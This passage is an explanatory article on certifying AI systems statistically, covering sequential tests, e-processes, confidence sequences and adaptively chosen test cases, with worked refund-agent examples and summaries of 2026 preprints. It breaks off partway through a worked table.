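# Certifying AI systems through sequential evaluations with probabilistic guarantees

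## What a statistical certificate claims and why the order of tests matters

Statistical certification of an AI system uses test results to support a published statement that the system meets a requirement, through a procedure whose chance of approving an unfit system has a known upper limit. Manufacturers have long accepted or rejected batches of goods based on a sample, and during the Second World War Abraham Wald and his colleagues at Columbia University worked out how an inspector could examine items one at a time and stop as soon as there was enough evidence. Certifying AI systems is harder because the textbook calculation assumes that nobody changes the test plan once testing has begun. Developers and auditors test a system many times before and after release, watch the results come in, choose new tests based on earlier results, and repair what fails before testing again. Much of the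 work that adapts the calculation to AI consists of preprints from 2026 whose evidence comes largely from simulation.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate states, based on tests, that a fixed system meets a specified requirement under specified conditions. For example, it might state that an AI agent handling refund requests decides fewer than 5% of them wrongly. Before an auditor can test this, someone has to settle which system and which requests the claim covers, what error limit applies, and how large a risk of a wrong certificate is tolerable. The auditor also needs a test plan that sets how many requests to run, how to pick them, and which results count as a pass.

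The system has to stay fixed because test results are evidence only about the system tested. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) defines the system broadly, as the model version together with its prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, all identified by a digest (a short code, computed from the files, that changes when they do). By that definition, a new system prompt makes a new system, which the old certificate does not cover.

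The operating distribution is the mix of cases the system meets in use, and the failure rate is the probability that it fails on a case drawn from that mix. Suppose the refund agent errs on 1% of routine requests and half of disputed ones. Its failure rate is 5.9% if 10% of requests are disputes, and 3.45% if 5% are. The same agent could therefore exceed a 5% limit at one shop but not at another, so a certificate issued for one mix gives no assurance about a different one. deVadoss therefore makes the declared mix part of the claim, along with an expiry date and a fallback for when the claim lapses.

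A certificate also has to make clear what counts as one case. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often start an agent from prepared states at successive milestones of a long harmful task and record whether it gets past each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluation with four milestones, ten runs at each, and no successes. From these results, it calculates how many attempts a deployed agent could make while its overall chance of completing the task stays at or below 1%, at an error level of 2.5%. The analytic bound covers 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

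The threshold is the limit on the failure rate, and people have to choose it because statistics cannot determine it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) make this choice a separate first stage, in which a competent authority publicly fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. The statistical test comes only after that. They compare the threshold to a speed limit, which reflects a decision about how many accidents a society will tolerate.

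The order also matters for a statistical reason. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, study updates to language models that are supposed to change behaviour only on a declared region of inputs, and they test whether decisions also change outside it. If developers could draw the region after the update, they would draw it around every decision that had changed, and any update would pass. Their protocol therefore requires the developer to publish a digest of the region before training. For systems that answer only when a prediction looks reliable, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, similarly require the auditor to fix the reliability score, the grouping of cases, the order in which to try cut-offs, and the distribution of cases before drawing the sample.

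### Which error the test controls

An auditor can make two kinds of error. The first is false certification, which means certifying a system whose failure rate is at or above the threshold. The error level, α (alpha), is the highest probability of false certification that the procedure allows. The second is failing to certify a system whose failure rate is below the threshold. The power of the test is the probability of certifying such a system.

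In certification, the null hypothesis, which is the claim the auditor tries to reject, should be that the system is not good enough. The auditor then needs evidence that the system is good enough before issuing a certificate. Suppose the auditor instead presumes that the refund agent meets its 5% limit and withholds the certificate only if the number of failures is significantly too high at α = 0.05. With 20 runs, it takes four failures to reach significance, so an agent that fails 10% of the time, twice the limit, passes 87% of such audits. Fewer runs generally make it even easier to pass.

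Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated two rules for releasing a model upgrade that must not be worse than the existing model, beyond a small tolerance, on any of several slices of the data. In one setting, with 32 slices and 512 examples per slice, the new model fell just outside the tolerance on a single slice. A rule that released the upgrade unless the tests detected harm let it through in 99.7% of 20,000 trials. A rule that required positive evidence on every slice let it through in 2.6%, against a target of 5%. The first rule released the bad model more often as the number of slices grew, up from 92.7% of trials with one slice, because its correction for multiple comparisons made harm harder to detect. *AgentAssay* (2026) takes the stricter approach to testing agents, and proves that an agent below the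 required pass rate gets a passing verdict with probability at most α.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest plan certifies a system only if every run is clean. If the true failure rate is p, one run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. An unfit system has p at or above the threshold t, so its chance of a spotless record is at most (1 − t)^n. The auditor keeps false certification within the error level by choosing n large enough that

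(1 − t)^n ≤ α.

For t = 5% and α = 0.05, a system that fails 5% of the time has a 5.1% chance of passing 58 runs in a row, which is just above α, and a 4.8% chance of passing 59. So 59 clean runs certify a failure rate below 5%. A threshold of 2% takes 149 clean runs, and 1% takes 299. In general, the number of clean runs must satisfy n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − t), which is close to 3/t for small t and α = 0.05. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same approximation to give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n runs without a failure.

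The plan requires few runs, but a system that fails even once does not pass, and good systems fail occasionally. An agent with a true failure rate of 2%, well inside a 5% limit, completes 59 runs without a failure only 30% of the time, and even an agent with a 1% failure rate does so only 55% of the time.

### When some runs fail

To tolerate some failures an auditor needs a bound that takes account of them, and the usual one is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. After k failures in n runs, consider some possible failure rate u and work out how likely a result at least this good, k failures or fewer, would be if u were the truth. This probability shrinks as u grows. The bound is the value of u at which it has shrunk to exactly α:

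Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(n − i) = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to place i failures among n runs. Any rate above the bound would have made so good a result less likely than α. With k = 0 the sum has a single term and the bound becomes 1 − α^(1/n), which is the zero-failure rule again.

The auditor certifies if the bound is at or below the threshold. Priye and colleagues show that this is the same as checking whether a system exactly at the threshold would have k or fewer failures with probability at most α. The auditor can therefore work out the largest permissible number of failures before the first run. The method is also exact for any sample size. The textbook alternative based on the normal distribution gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures, so 59 runs without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at zero.

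deVadoss's simulations, all on synthetic data, use 400 runs, a failure threshold of 5% and α = 0.025. A system exactly at the threshold would fail 20 times on average. It has a 1.9% chance of failing 11 times or fewer and a 3.6% chance of failing 12 times or fewer, so the auditor may accept at most 11 failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 4.87% after 11 failures and 5.18% after 12. An observed failure rate of 3% (12 out of 400) is therefore too high to certify a rate below 5%.

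How often systems of different quality pass this audit follows from the binomial distribution.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing (at most 11 failures in 400 runs) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 89.0% |
| 3% | 46.0% |
| 4% | 12.2% |
| 5% (the threshold) | 1.9% |
| 6% | 0.2% |

The lower rows show the protection against false certification. The middle of the table shows its drawback, which is that a system with a 3% failure rate meets the requirement but still fails more than half of its audits. A failed audit is therefore weak evidence that a system is unfit, and a developer who believes in the system has good reason to request another.

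More runs help, but the number needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. Priye and colleagues calculated the sample needed for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, a single group of cases needs 179 examples, and fifty groups that share a total error level of 5% need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. The required sample depends much less on the number of simultaneous claims than on how far the true error rate is below the limit.

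All these figures assume that runs are independent and have the same probability of failure. For learned control policies, *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this assumption by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every test episode. Forty paraphrases of one refund request would not count as forty independent runs, because an agent that mishandles the request once will probably mishandle most of them. Grading can also introduce dependence, and *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that inferred feedback or learned evaluators can make a system appear certified while it violates its constraints.

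### What the confidence level means

An error level of 2.5%, often expressed as 97.5% confidence, describes the procedure. If auditors applied the 400-run plan to many systems at or above the threshold, they would certify at most 2.5% of them. Zhang and colleagues note that such a guarantee is "not a posterior probability for the observed model", nor a bound on the share of bad models among those released.

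The difference can be large. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems to the 400-run audit, of which 980 fail 5% of the time and 20 fail 2% of the time. The auditor will certify about 19 of the unfit systems and about 18 of the fit ones. More than half of the certificates are false, yet the procedure still meets its guarantee. If all 1,000 systems failed 2% of the time, no certificate would be false. Estimating the probability that a particular certified system is unfit therefore requires information about the systems submitted for testing, which the 400 runs don't provide.

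The confidence level also does not apply to individual decisions. A refund agent with a correct certificate at the 5% threshold may still get nearly one request in twenty wrong.

### How later tests come to depend on earlier ones

The binomial calculation assumes that the number of runs is set in advance, that cases are drawn from the operating distribution, and that a single system makes a single attempt at certification. Adaptive testing violates the first assumption when earlier results determine when to stop, and the second when they determine which case comes next. Developers usually repair a system that fails and try again, which violates the third.

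Choosing when to stop based on the results can raise the chance of false certification. At a failure threshold of 5% and α = 0.05, an auditor may certify after 59 runs without a failure, after 93 runs with at most one, or after 124 with at most two. Any one of these plans, if chosen beforehand, keeps the chance of false certification just below 5%. But suppose the auditor starts with the 59-run plan, continues to 93 and then 124 if failures prevent certification, and certifies at the first opportunity. A system exactly at the threshold then has a 4.85% chance of passing at the first checkpoint, a further 2.63% at the second and 1.78% at the third, for a total of 9.26%. Certification ends the test, while a system that misses one checkpoint can still pass a later one, so extra checkpoints can only add false certificates. In simulations by Usama and Qadir, an auditor who recalculated the Clopper–Pearson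 bound after every five samples falsely certified 33% of updates that were exactly at a 2% limit, against a nominal 5%.

*Sequential Certification of Partially Identified Product Targets* (2026) also warns that a fixed-sample interval can lose its coverage under repeated inspection. A sound definition of error has to cover the whole test, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call an evaluator valid only if the probability that it *ever* certifies an unsafe system is at most α. They also require separate calibration for any rule whose sample sizes or pass mark someone picked after seeing results. E-processes, which are running measures of evidence, meet this standard no matter when testing stops.

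Choosing test cases based on earlier results can bias an audit even when the number of runs is fixed. The refund agent with a failure rate of 5.9% fails on 1% of routine requests and half of disputed ones. If an auditor sees a few disputes fail in a trial session, files them as a known problem and spends all 400 runs of the audit on routine requests, this unfit agent will pass 99.9% of the time. Pursuing failures biases the result upward. If the agent failed on only 20% of disputes, its overall failure rate would be 2.9%, within the limit, but an auditor who spent half of the runs on disputes would expect to see a rate of 10.5%. In both audits, the binomial formula gives a bound only for the mix of requests the auditor tested. Switching test suites because of earlier scores has the same effect on a larger scale.

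Test cases chosen adaptively can still support a certificate if the auditor controls and records each case's probability of being selected. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, combines these probabilities with surrogate scores, which are predictions of the model's performance that take little compute. Under its assumptions, the resulting bound holds no matter when testing stops.

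Each time a developer repairs and retests an agent, the agent gets another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an agent's failure rate is exactly at the 5% threshold and the repairs don't change it. Each audit of 59 fresh runs gives it a 4.8% chance of passing, and over ten audits the chance of at least one pass is 39%. If it passes the tenth, someone who reads only that report will see 59 clean runs and nothing wrong. Limiting the chance of false certification across all the attempts therefore requires an error budget, which is a total allowed probability of error that the attempts share.

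The problem is worse if the developer uses the failed test cases to repair the system and the auditor then reuses them, because the new version may have learned the test. It may handle the 12 requests it failed in the last audit but do no better on the thousands like them. Zhang and colleagues treat a repair after a failed test as a new statistical attempt, which needs new data or a sequential design declared beforehand. They also simulated a related shortcut, in which a developer tries many candidates on one set of test data and releases any that passes. With 100 candidates, all slightly below the required standard, this led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error level among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

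The dependence can arise even without a failure. If a developer adopts an update because it passed on some audit data, the next update builds on a model that those data helped to select. Usama and Qadir then require either fresh data for the next certificate or an error level strict enough to cover every sequence of adopted updates that the earlier results could have produced.

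## Tests that stop when the evidence is sufficient

An auditor who pays for every run of an agent would like to stop as soon as the results are conclusive. Ordinary tests do not allow this, because their error rate holds only for a single look at the data. Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago, because they have an ethical reason to end a trial once one treatment proves better. If they compare two equally good treatments five times at equal intervals, each time at the 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at some point. The chance would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but it is lower here because each look includes the data from earlier looks. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes how McPherson, a statistician, found that ten looks raise the false-positive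 rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at the 1.07% level each time brings it back to 5%.

AI auditors can check their results far more often. In Usama and Qadir's simulation, constantly rechecking a bound led to 33% false certificates. An auditor who computed the same bound only once, after 20,000 samples, falsely certified 4.4%, within the nominal 5%. The bound is therefore sound, and the excess comes entirely from rechecking it.

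### Planned looks

One remedy is to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and make each one stricter. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares three such schemes for a trial with five equally spaced looks and an overall level of 5%. Pocock's scheme requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires 0.001 at the first four looks and 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming scheme starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.04 by the last look. Pocock's scheme makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to its full length must then pass a much stricter final test than it would have without the early looks.

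Alpha spending makes the timing more flexible. The investigators choose a function α*(t) that gives the total error they may have used up by the time they have collected a fraction t of the planned data. It starts at 0 and reaches α when t = 1. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the functions that Lan and DeMets proposed to approximate the two best-known schemes:

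Pocock: α*(t) = α · ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming: α*(t) = 2(1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.96 for α = 5%. Halfway through the trial, the Pocock function has spent 3.1 of the 5 percentage points, and the O'Brien–Fleming function only 0.6. At each look, the investigators work out the cut-off that uses up exactly the error newly available.

An auditor may look at the results at irregular times, but the timing must not depend on the results. An auditor who looks early because the last thirty runs went well breaks this condition. So does one who narrowly misses the cut-off at the planned end and orders another hundred runs. The planned looks have already used all of the test's allowed error probability, so none is left for the extra runs.

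### Wald's test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the auditor check the results after every run. It compares two failure rates, which for the refund agent could be the 5% threshold and a rate of 2% that the auditor would be glad to certify. After each run, the auditor divides the probability of the results so far at a 2% failure rate by their probability at 5%. If the runs are independent, each clean run multiplies this ratio by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.

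The test has two boundaries. If β is the acceptable chance of refusing an agent that fails 2% of the time, the auditor certifies when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, refuses when it falls to β/(1 − α), and keeps testing in between. For α = 5% and β = 20%, the boundaries are 16 and 0.21. An agent then passes if its first 90 runs are all clean, and is refused if it fails twice within the first ten. The boundaries are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past them instead of landing exactly on them.

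Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all tests whose error probabilities at the two chosen rates are no higher, none needs fewer runs on average at either rate. Wald's test can need far fewer runs on average than a fixed plan with the same error targets, which takes 234 runs and accepts up to six failures. Usama and Qadir's lower bound on the average length of any valid sequential test is 157 runs for an agent that fails 2% of the time, and Wald's test comes fairly close to it.

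The test is optimal only at the two chosen rates. If an agent fails about 3.3% of the time, the gains from clean runs and the losses from failures cancel out on average in the logarithm of the ratio, so the ratio drifts toward neither boundary and the test can take a long time.

### Evidence as winnings from bets

A certificate needs only the upper boundary, since an auditor who is not yet convinced can continue or give up. Without the lower boundary, the test never rejects a good agent, so β drops to zero and the upper boundary becomes 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The ratio can then be interpreted as the money held by an auditor who starts with one unit and bets on each run against the claim that the agent is unfit. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, and the auditor should not expect to make a profit. Turning one unit into 20 is therefore strong evidence that the claim is false.

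An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, like the final wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and never gets favourable odds. An e-process is a running record of that wealth, and its value whenever the gambler stops is an e-value.

In the refund example, the null hypothesis is a failure rate of 5% or more, and the auditor bets on 2%. Each clean run multiplies the wealth by 0.98/0.95, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. With no failures, the wealth reaches 20 after 97 runs, compared with the 59 runs needed under the zero-failure rule. Each failure adds about 29 clean runs to the number required, so an agent that fails once can still be certified after 127 runs.

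For the guarantee to hold, the bet must be fair or losing at every rate covered by the null hypothesis, and not only at 5%. If the true failure rate is p, the expected multiplier for one run is

(1 − p) · 0.98/0.95 + p · 0.4.

At p = 5%, this is 0.98 + 0.02 = 1, so the bet is fair. The expression falls as p rises because losing becomes more likely. At 10% it is 0.968, so the auditor loses about 3% of the stake per run on average. At the hoped-for rate of 2% it is 1.019, so the bet is favourable.

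The 59-run rule is a bet of the same kind. An auditor who bets on a failure rate of 0% multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95 after every clean run and reaches 20 after 59 of them, but a single failure reduces the wealth to zero permanently. The bet on 2% needs 38 more clean runs to reach 20, but its wealth can recover after a failure.

The choice of bet strongly affects how long testing takes, but not its validity. When the auditor bets on a failure rate of 2%, an agent with a true rate of 1% needs about 140 runs on average, one at 2% needs about 250, and one at 3% needs over 1,100. An agent at 4% meets the requirement but will probably never be certified, because over many runs its failures lower the logarithm of the auditor's capital by more than its clean runs raise it.

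An auditor who does not know what failure rate to expect can divide the initial stake among several bets and add up the proceeds. The total is still not expected to grow if the null hypothesis is true. Usama and Qadir put half of the stake on a rate of zero and spread the rest evenly over nine rates, from one tenth to nine tenths of the limit. With a 5% threshold, this mixture certifies after 68 clean runs, much sooner than the bet on 2% alone. With one failure, it needs 151 runs, compared with 127 for the bet on 2%, because the failure wipes out the half staked on zero and all its winnings.

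The auditor may change the bet between runs based on earlier results, but must set each bet before the next result is known. The runs don't have to be fully independent, as long as an unfit agent always has at least a 5% chance of failing the next case, whatever has happened so far. Fresh draws from the operating distribution meet this condition, but a long series of paraphrases of one request may not.

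### Why the bar holds at every moment

The bar of 1/α is valid however often the auditor looks because of an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. The proof takes only a few lines. Let W be the auditor's wealth, starting at 1, and suppose the null hypothesis is true, so that every bet is fair or losing. Let the auditor stop betting when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or after n runs if it never does. Stopping early only replaces fair or losing bets with no bet at all, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. The wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever it has reached the bar. Therefore

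1 ≥ E[W] ≥ (1/α) · P(the wealth reaches 1/α within n runs),

and multiplying by α shows that the probability is at most α. Since this is true for every n, it also covers a test with no time limit.

For an unfit agent, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%. Because this bound covers every point at which the wealth could reach 20, the auditor can check the results after each run, stop at any time, or order more runs if the results are disappointing. P-values do not generally allow this, which Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) list among the limitations of p-values in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*. They use e-processes to choose settings for trained models using fewer labelled examples.

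### Confidence sequences

The bets so far test a single threshold. To get an interval for the failure rate, the auditor can open a separate account for every possible rate r and use it to bet against the claim that r is the true rate. After each run, the interval consists of all the rates whose accounts have never reached 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. These intervals form a confidence sequence. By Ville's inequality, the account for the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so with a probability of at least 95%, every interval from the first run to the last contains the true rate.

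Usama and Qadir's version spreads the stake in each account evenly over all rates q from 0 to 100%. After t runs with k failures, the account against r holds

∫₀¹ q^k (1 − q)^(t − k) dq / [r^k (1 − r)^(t − k)].

With no failures, this simplifies to 1/[(t + 1)(1 − r)^t]. The upper end of the interval drops below 5% after 158 failure-free runs and below 2% after 451. This takes more runs than a bet against one threshold, but the auditor gets a valid bound for every threshold at once, so they can choose which one to report after seeing the results.

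Usama and Qadir simulated how much testing this requires. They ran 2,000 audits at each true rate, with a limit of 2% and a check every five samples. Each cell of the table gives the share of audits that ended in a certificate, followed by the median number of samples it took.

| True rate | Clopper–Pearson, rechecked | One-sided bet | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100%, 150 samples | 100%, 175 samples | 100%, 455 samples |
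| 0.5% | 100%, 240 samples | 100%, 385 samples | 100%, 910 samples |
| 1% | 100%, 390 samples | 100%, 1,070 samples | 100%, 2,340 samples |
| 1.5% | 100%, 1,030 samples | 99.1%, 5,310 samples | 90.8%, 10,350 samples |
| 2% (the limit) | 33.2% | 3.3% | 0.05% |
| 2.5% | 5.9% | 1.3% | 0% |

The rechecked bound needs few samples in the upper rows, but only by certifying a third of the updates at the limit. The one-sided bet, the mixture with half of the stake on zero, needs somewhat more samples and certifies at most 5% of those updates. The confidence sequence is far more cautious than necessary for a single limit and needs more than twice as many samples as the bet.

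The one-sided test requires less testing, but the auditor must declare the limit beforehand. Usama and Qadir had not recorded a limit when they committed to the declared regions for their real updates. To use the test anyway, they divided its error level by 16 to account for every combination of four candidate models and four possible limits.

### Dependent steps within one run

All the bets above treat a complete run as one result. But an agent's run has many steps, such as searches, tool calls and pieces of reasoning, and an operator may want to stop a failing run before it finishes. The steps depend heavily on each other. For example, an agent that misreads an order number in its first step will probably look up the wrong customer later.

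Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply sequential testing to this problem. After each step, a verifier, which is a model that judges the agent's work, gives the run so far a score. Their null hypothesis is that the run will end successfully, so the error they control is a false alarm, which means flagging a run that would have succeeded. The evidence after step t is a density ratio:

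M_t = p_fail(s₁, …, s_t) / p_success(s₁, …, s_t),

where s₁ to s_t are the scores so far, p_fail is their joint probability density in failing runs, and p_success is their joint density in successful ones.

Both densities describe the whole sequence, so they already include the dependence between steps. Each new score multiplies the ratio by p_fail(s_t given the earlier scores) / p_success(s_t given the earlier scores). The expected multiplier in a successful run is the average of this fraction over all possible scores, weighted by p_success. The weights cancel the denominator and leave the sum of p_fail over all possible scores, which is 1. The bet is therefore fair at every step, however strongly the steps depend on each other. Sadhuka and colleagues also show that no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm in failing runs, so none accumulates evidence faster in this sense.

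The conditional probabilities matter when scores depend on earlier ones. Suppose 20% of scores in successful runs and 60% in failing runs are low overall, but after one low score the next is also low 60% of the time in successful runs and 90% in failing runs. The second low score should multiply the evidence of failure by 90/60, or 1.5. An operator who treated the steps as independent would multiply it by 60/20, or 3. After a low score, the expected multiplier in a successful run would then be 2 instead of 1, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

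In practice, nobody knows the two densities. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs with known outcomes, by training a simple classifier for each step to predict success from the scores so far. An estimated ratio is not exactly a fair bet, so a threshold of 1/α may not limit the chance of a false alarm to α. They set aside other labelled runs, record the highest value the estimated ratio reaches in each successful one, and choose a threshold high enough that, with probability 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs would cross it. The overall chance of a false alarm is then at most α + δ. With the split between α and δ used in their experiments, limiting this chance to 5% requires at least 116 successful runs just to set the threshold. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the method never raises an alarm.

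The tests covered six sets of mathematics and question-answering problems and three agents, and the false alarm rate stayed within the chosen error level in all of them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the method caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones at an error level of 40%. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping flagged runs early kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy and used 84% of the tokens. An error level of 40% may suit an operator who wants to save computing time, but a certificate would need a much lower one.

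*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the calibrated bar is necessary. On MATH solutions by a small Mistral model, *E-valuator* exceeded the permitted false alarm rate at error levels of 5% and 10% with the theoretical bar of 1/α, but stayed within the limit with the calibrated bar. A much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when the verifier's score falls below one calibrated cut-off, was about as good at catching failures on MATH and raised its alarms earlier. Sadhuka and colleagues had found a similar cut-off much weaker, catching only 36% of failing runs on HotpotQA. The two teams used different verifiers, which may explain much of the difference, so it remains unclear whether the density ratio is better than a simple cut-off.

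Both methods rely on calibration runs that resemble the runs the operator will monitor. If the agent, the verifier or the mix of tasks changes, the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold.

### Whether the stopping rule should matter

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the plan for stopping a test should affect its conclusion. Suppose two auditors each test the refund agent 93 times and see one failure. The first planned 93 runs from the start, which keeps the chance of false certification below 5%, and may certify the agent. The second would have certified it after 59 clean runs. This extra opportunity to pass raises the chance of false certification to 7.5%, so the second auditor may not certify the agent, even though the results are the same and only the auditors' intentions differ.

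Many statisticians find this absurd. According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence the data provide about the failure rate p is contained in the likelihood, the probability of the observed results at each possible value of p. Both auditors have the same likelihood, p(1 − p)^92. Bayesians reach the same conclusion because they multiply the likelihood by a prior, a distribution expressing their beliefs about p before the test, and the stopping plan does not enter the calculation. If both auditors start by considering all rates equally likely, both end up 95.2% sure that the agent's failure rate is below 5%.

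Frequentists respond that a procedure should be judged by how often it leads to error. *Sequential Medical Trials* (Anscombe, 1963) says that Peter Armitage, who developed sequential designs for medicine, made control of both error probabilities "a primary requirement".

In the Usama and Qadir simulation, an auditor who starts by treating all rates as equally likely, and certifies on becoming 95% sure, would certify at every check where the Clopper–Pearson auditor would, and sometimes earlier. This auditor would therefore also falsely certify at least a third of the updates at the limit. With no cap on the number of samples, such an update would be certain to pass eventually.

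Bayesians can reply that their prior gives no weight to a rate of exactly 2%, and that an auditor who expects many submissions to sit right at the limit should choose a prior that reflects this. If the rates of submitted updates really do follow the prior, at least 95% of those certified will meet the limit, whatever the stopping rule. This guarantee concerns the share of certificates that are false, which the frequentist error level does not determine. But it depends on the prior being right, and an auditor seldom knows the quality of the systems that developers choose to submit. Developers also have a motive to stop testing when the results happen to look good. For a certificate that strangers will rely on, a bound on the chance of false certification that holds for every unfit system seems safer.

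E-processes remove much of the conflict. If both auditors had bet on 2%, each would now hold 0.4 × (0.98/0.95)^92, or about 7 units, regardless of their plans. They could not certify yet, but they could keep testing. The evidence depends only on the results, as the likelihood principle requires, and the error level still holds. However, the first auditor loses the certificate that the fixed plan would have allowed.

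A Bayesian can also accept the figure of 7, because it is the factor by which the results should shift the odds from a rate of 5% to a rate of 2%. The two approaches can disagree when the null hypothesis covers many rates. A Bayesian might compare 2% with an average over all rates from 5% to 100%, each equally likely. Most of those rates are so high that a few clean runs nearly rule them out, and after only 13 clean runs the results favour 2% by a factor of more than 20. But an agent with a 5% failure rate has a 51% chance of completing 13 runs without a failure. To limit false certification, the auditor has to bet against the unfit agent that is hardest to detect, the one whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold.

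## Choosing the next test from earlier results

A valid stopping rule lets an auditor end a test at any time, but the bets behind it assume that each case comes from the operating distribution. An auditor with a small budget would rather test cases where the agent seems likely to fail. The label, a judgement by a person or another model on whether an answer was right, is often the expensive part. *Active Testing* (2021) showed that evaluators can estimate a model's accuracy more precisely, and with fewer labels, by choosing which cases to label. Cases chosen this way no longer follow the operating distribution, so the auditor has to calculate the results differently.

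### Why hard cases distort the average

The refund agent gets 20% of disputes wrong and has an overall failure rate of 2.9%. It is expected to fail 10.5% of tests if half of the cases are disputes, and 16.2% if 80% are. The average failure rate in testing therefore depends on the auditor's choice of cases as much as on the agent. More runs do not help, since they only narrow the interval around this average, not around the overall failure rate.

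An estimate can remain biased even if the evaluator combines results from the selected cases with predictions for the whole pool. In the *CELEUS* experiments, one estimate did this but ignored how likely each case was to be selected. Throughout the evaluation, it was off by about one percentage point on two benchmarks and two points on a third, which is a large error when the limit is 5%.

### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

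Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general solution for sample surveys in 1952. The auditor records the probability of selecting each case and divides that case's outcome by it, so a case that is twice as likely to be selected counts half as much. For the refund agent, each run's weight is its request type's share of actual use divided by that type's share of the test. A run scores its weight if it fails and zero if it succeeds.

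| | Routine requests | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actual use | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a failure | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 20% |
| Contribution to the expected score | 0.5 × 1% × 1.8 = 0.9% | 0.5 × 20% × 0.2 = 2.0% |

The contributions add up to 2.9%, the true failure rate.

Suppose the first dispute fails and the auditor raises the share of disputes to 80%. A failed dispute then counts as 0.125 and a failed routine request as 4.5. The expected score of the next run is 0.8 × 20% × 0.125 + 0.2 × 1% × 4.5, again 2.9%. The selection probability cancels because it is both the chance of picking the case and the denominator of the weight. The auditor can therefore change it before every run in response to earlier results, and the average over a preset number of runs still has an expected value of 2.9%.

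The auditor has to fix each type of case's chance of selection before seeing the outcome. Suppose an auditor runs one dispute and one routine request each time, keeps whichever fails, and tosses a coin if neither or both do. Each type seems to have a 50% chance of selection, but with the weights in the table the expected score is 5.6%, almost double the true rate. Every type of case also needs some chance of selection. If the auditor stops testing routine requests, the expected score falls to 2.0%, and no weight can restore the missing 0.9 points. Finally, the accuracy of the weights depends on how well the auditor knows how common disputes are in use.

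Weighting removes the bias but can make the estimate less precise. Drawing a third of the test cases from disputes gives a variance about 39% lower than random sampling does, so the test needs about 39% fewer runs for the same precision. Drawing 80% from disputes gives a variance 50% higher than random sampling does, because each rare routine failure then counts 4.5 times as much.

The binomial bound does not apply to weighted scores, but the auditor can still bet on them. To test a limit of 5%, the auditor multiplies the wealth after each run by

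1 + λ · (0.05 − score),

where λ is a stake chosen before the run. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the wealth is an e-process. The wealth must not become negative, however, and the largest possible score therefore limits the stake. With random sampling, the boldest bet reaches the bar of 20 after 59 clean runs. It takes 107 clean runs if half of the cases are disputes and 269 if 80% are. For an agent that hardly ever fails, hunting for hard cases can thus delay a certificate for the overall failure rate.

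### Predicting the cases that nobody has labelled

*CELEUS* reduces the variance further by predicting the outcomes that the evaluator has not seen. The evaluator starts with a fixed pool of N cases and gives each a surrogate score between 0 and 1, a guess at whether the model gets it wrong. In each round, the evaluator picks one of the remaining cases, labels it, and computes a fresh estimate of the pool's failure rate:

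(known outcomes + predictions for the remaining cases) / N + (outcome − prediction) / (N · q),

where q is the probability of selecting the case just labelled. The predictions fill the gaps, and the last term corrects them.

For example, suppose a pool has four cases and the model fails only on case A, so the true failure rate is 25%. The predictions add up to 1.2, so the uncorrected estimate is 1.2/4, or 30%.

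| Case | Outcome | Prediction | Chance of selection | Estimate if selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (failure) | 0.8 | 20% | 0.30 + 0.2/(4 × 0.2) = 0.55 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.30 − 0.4/(4 × 0.4) = 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.30 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.30 |

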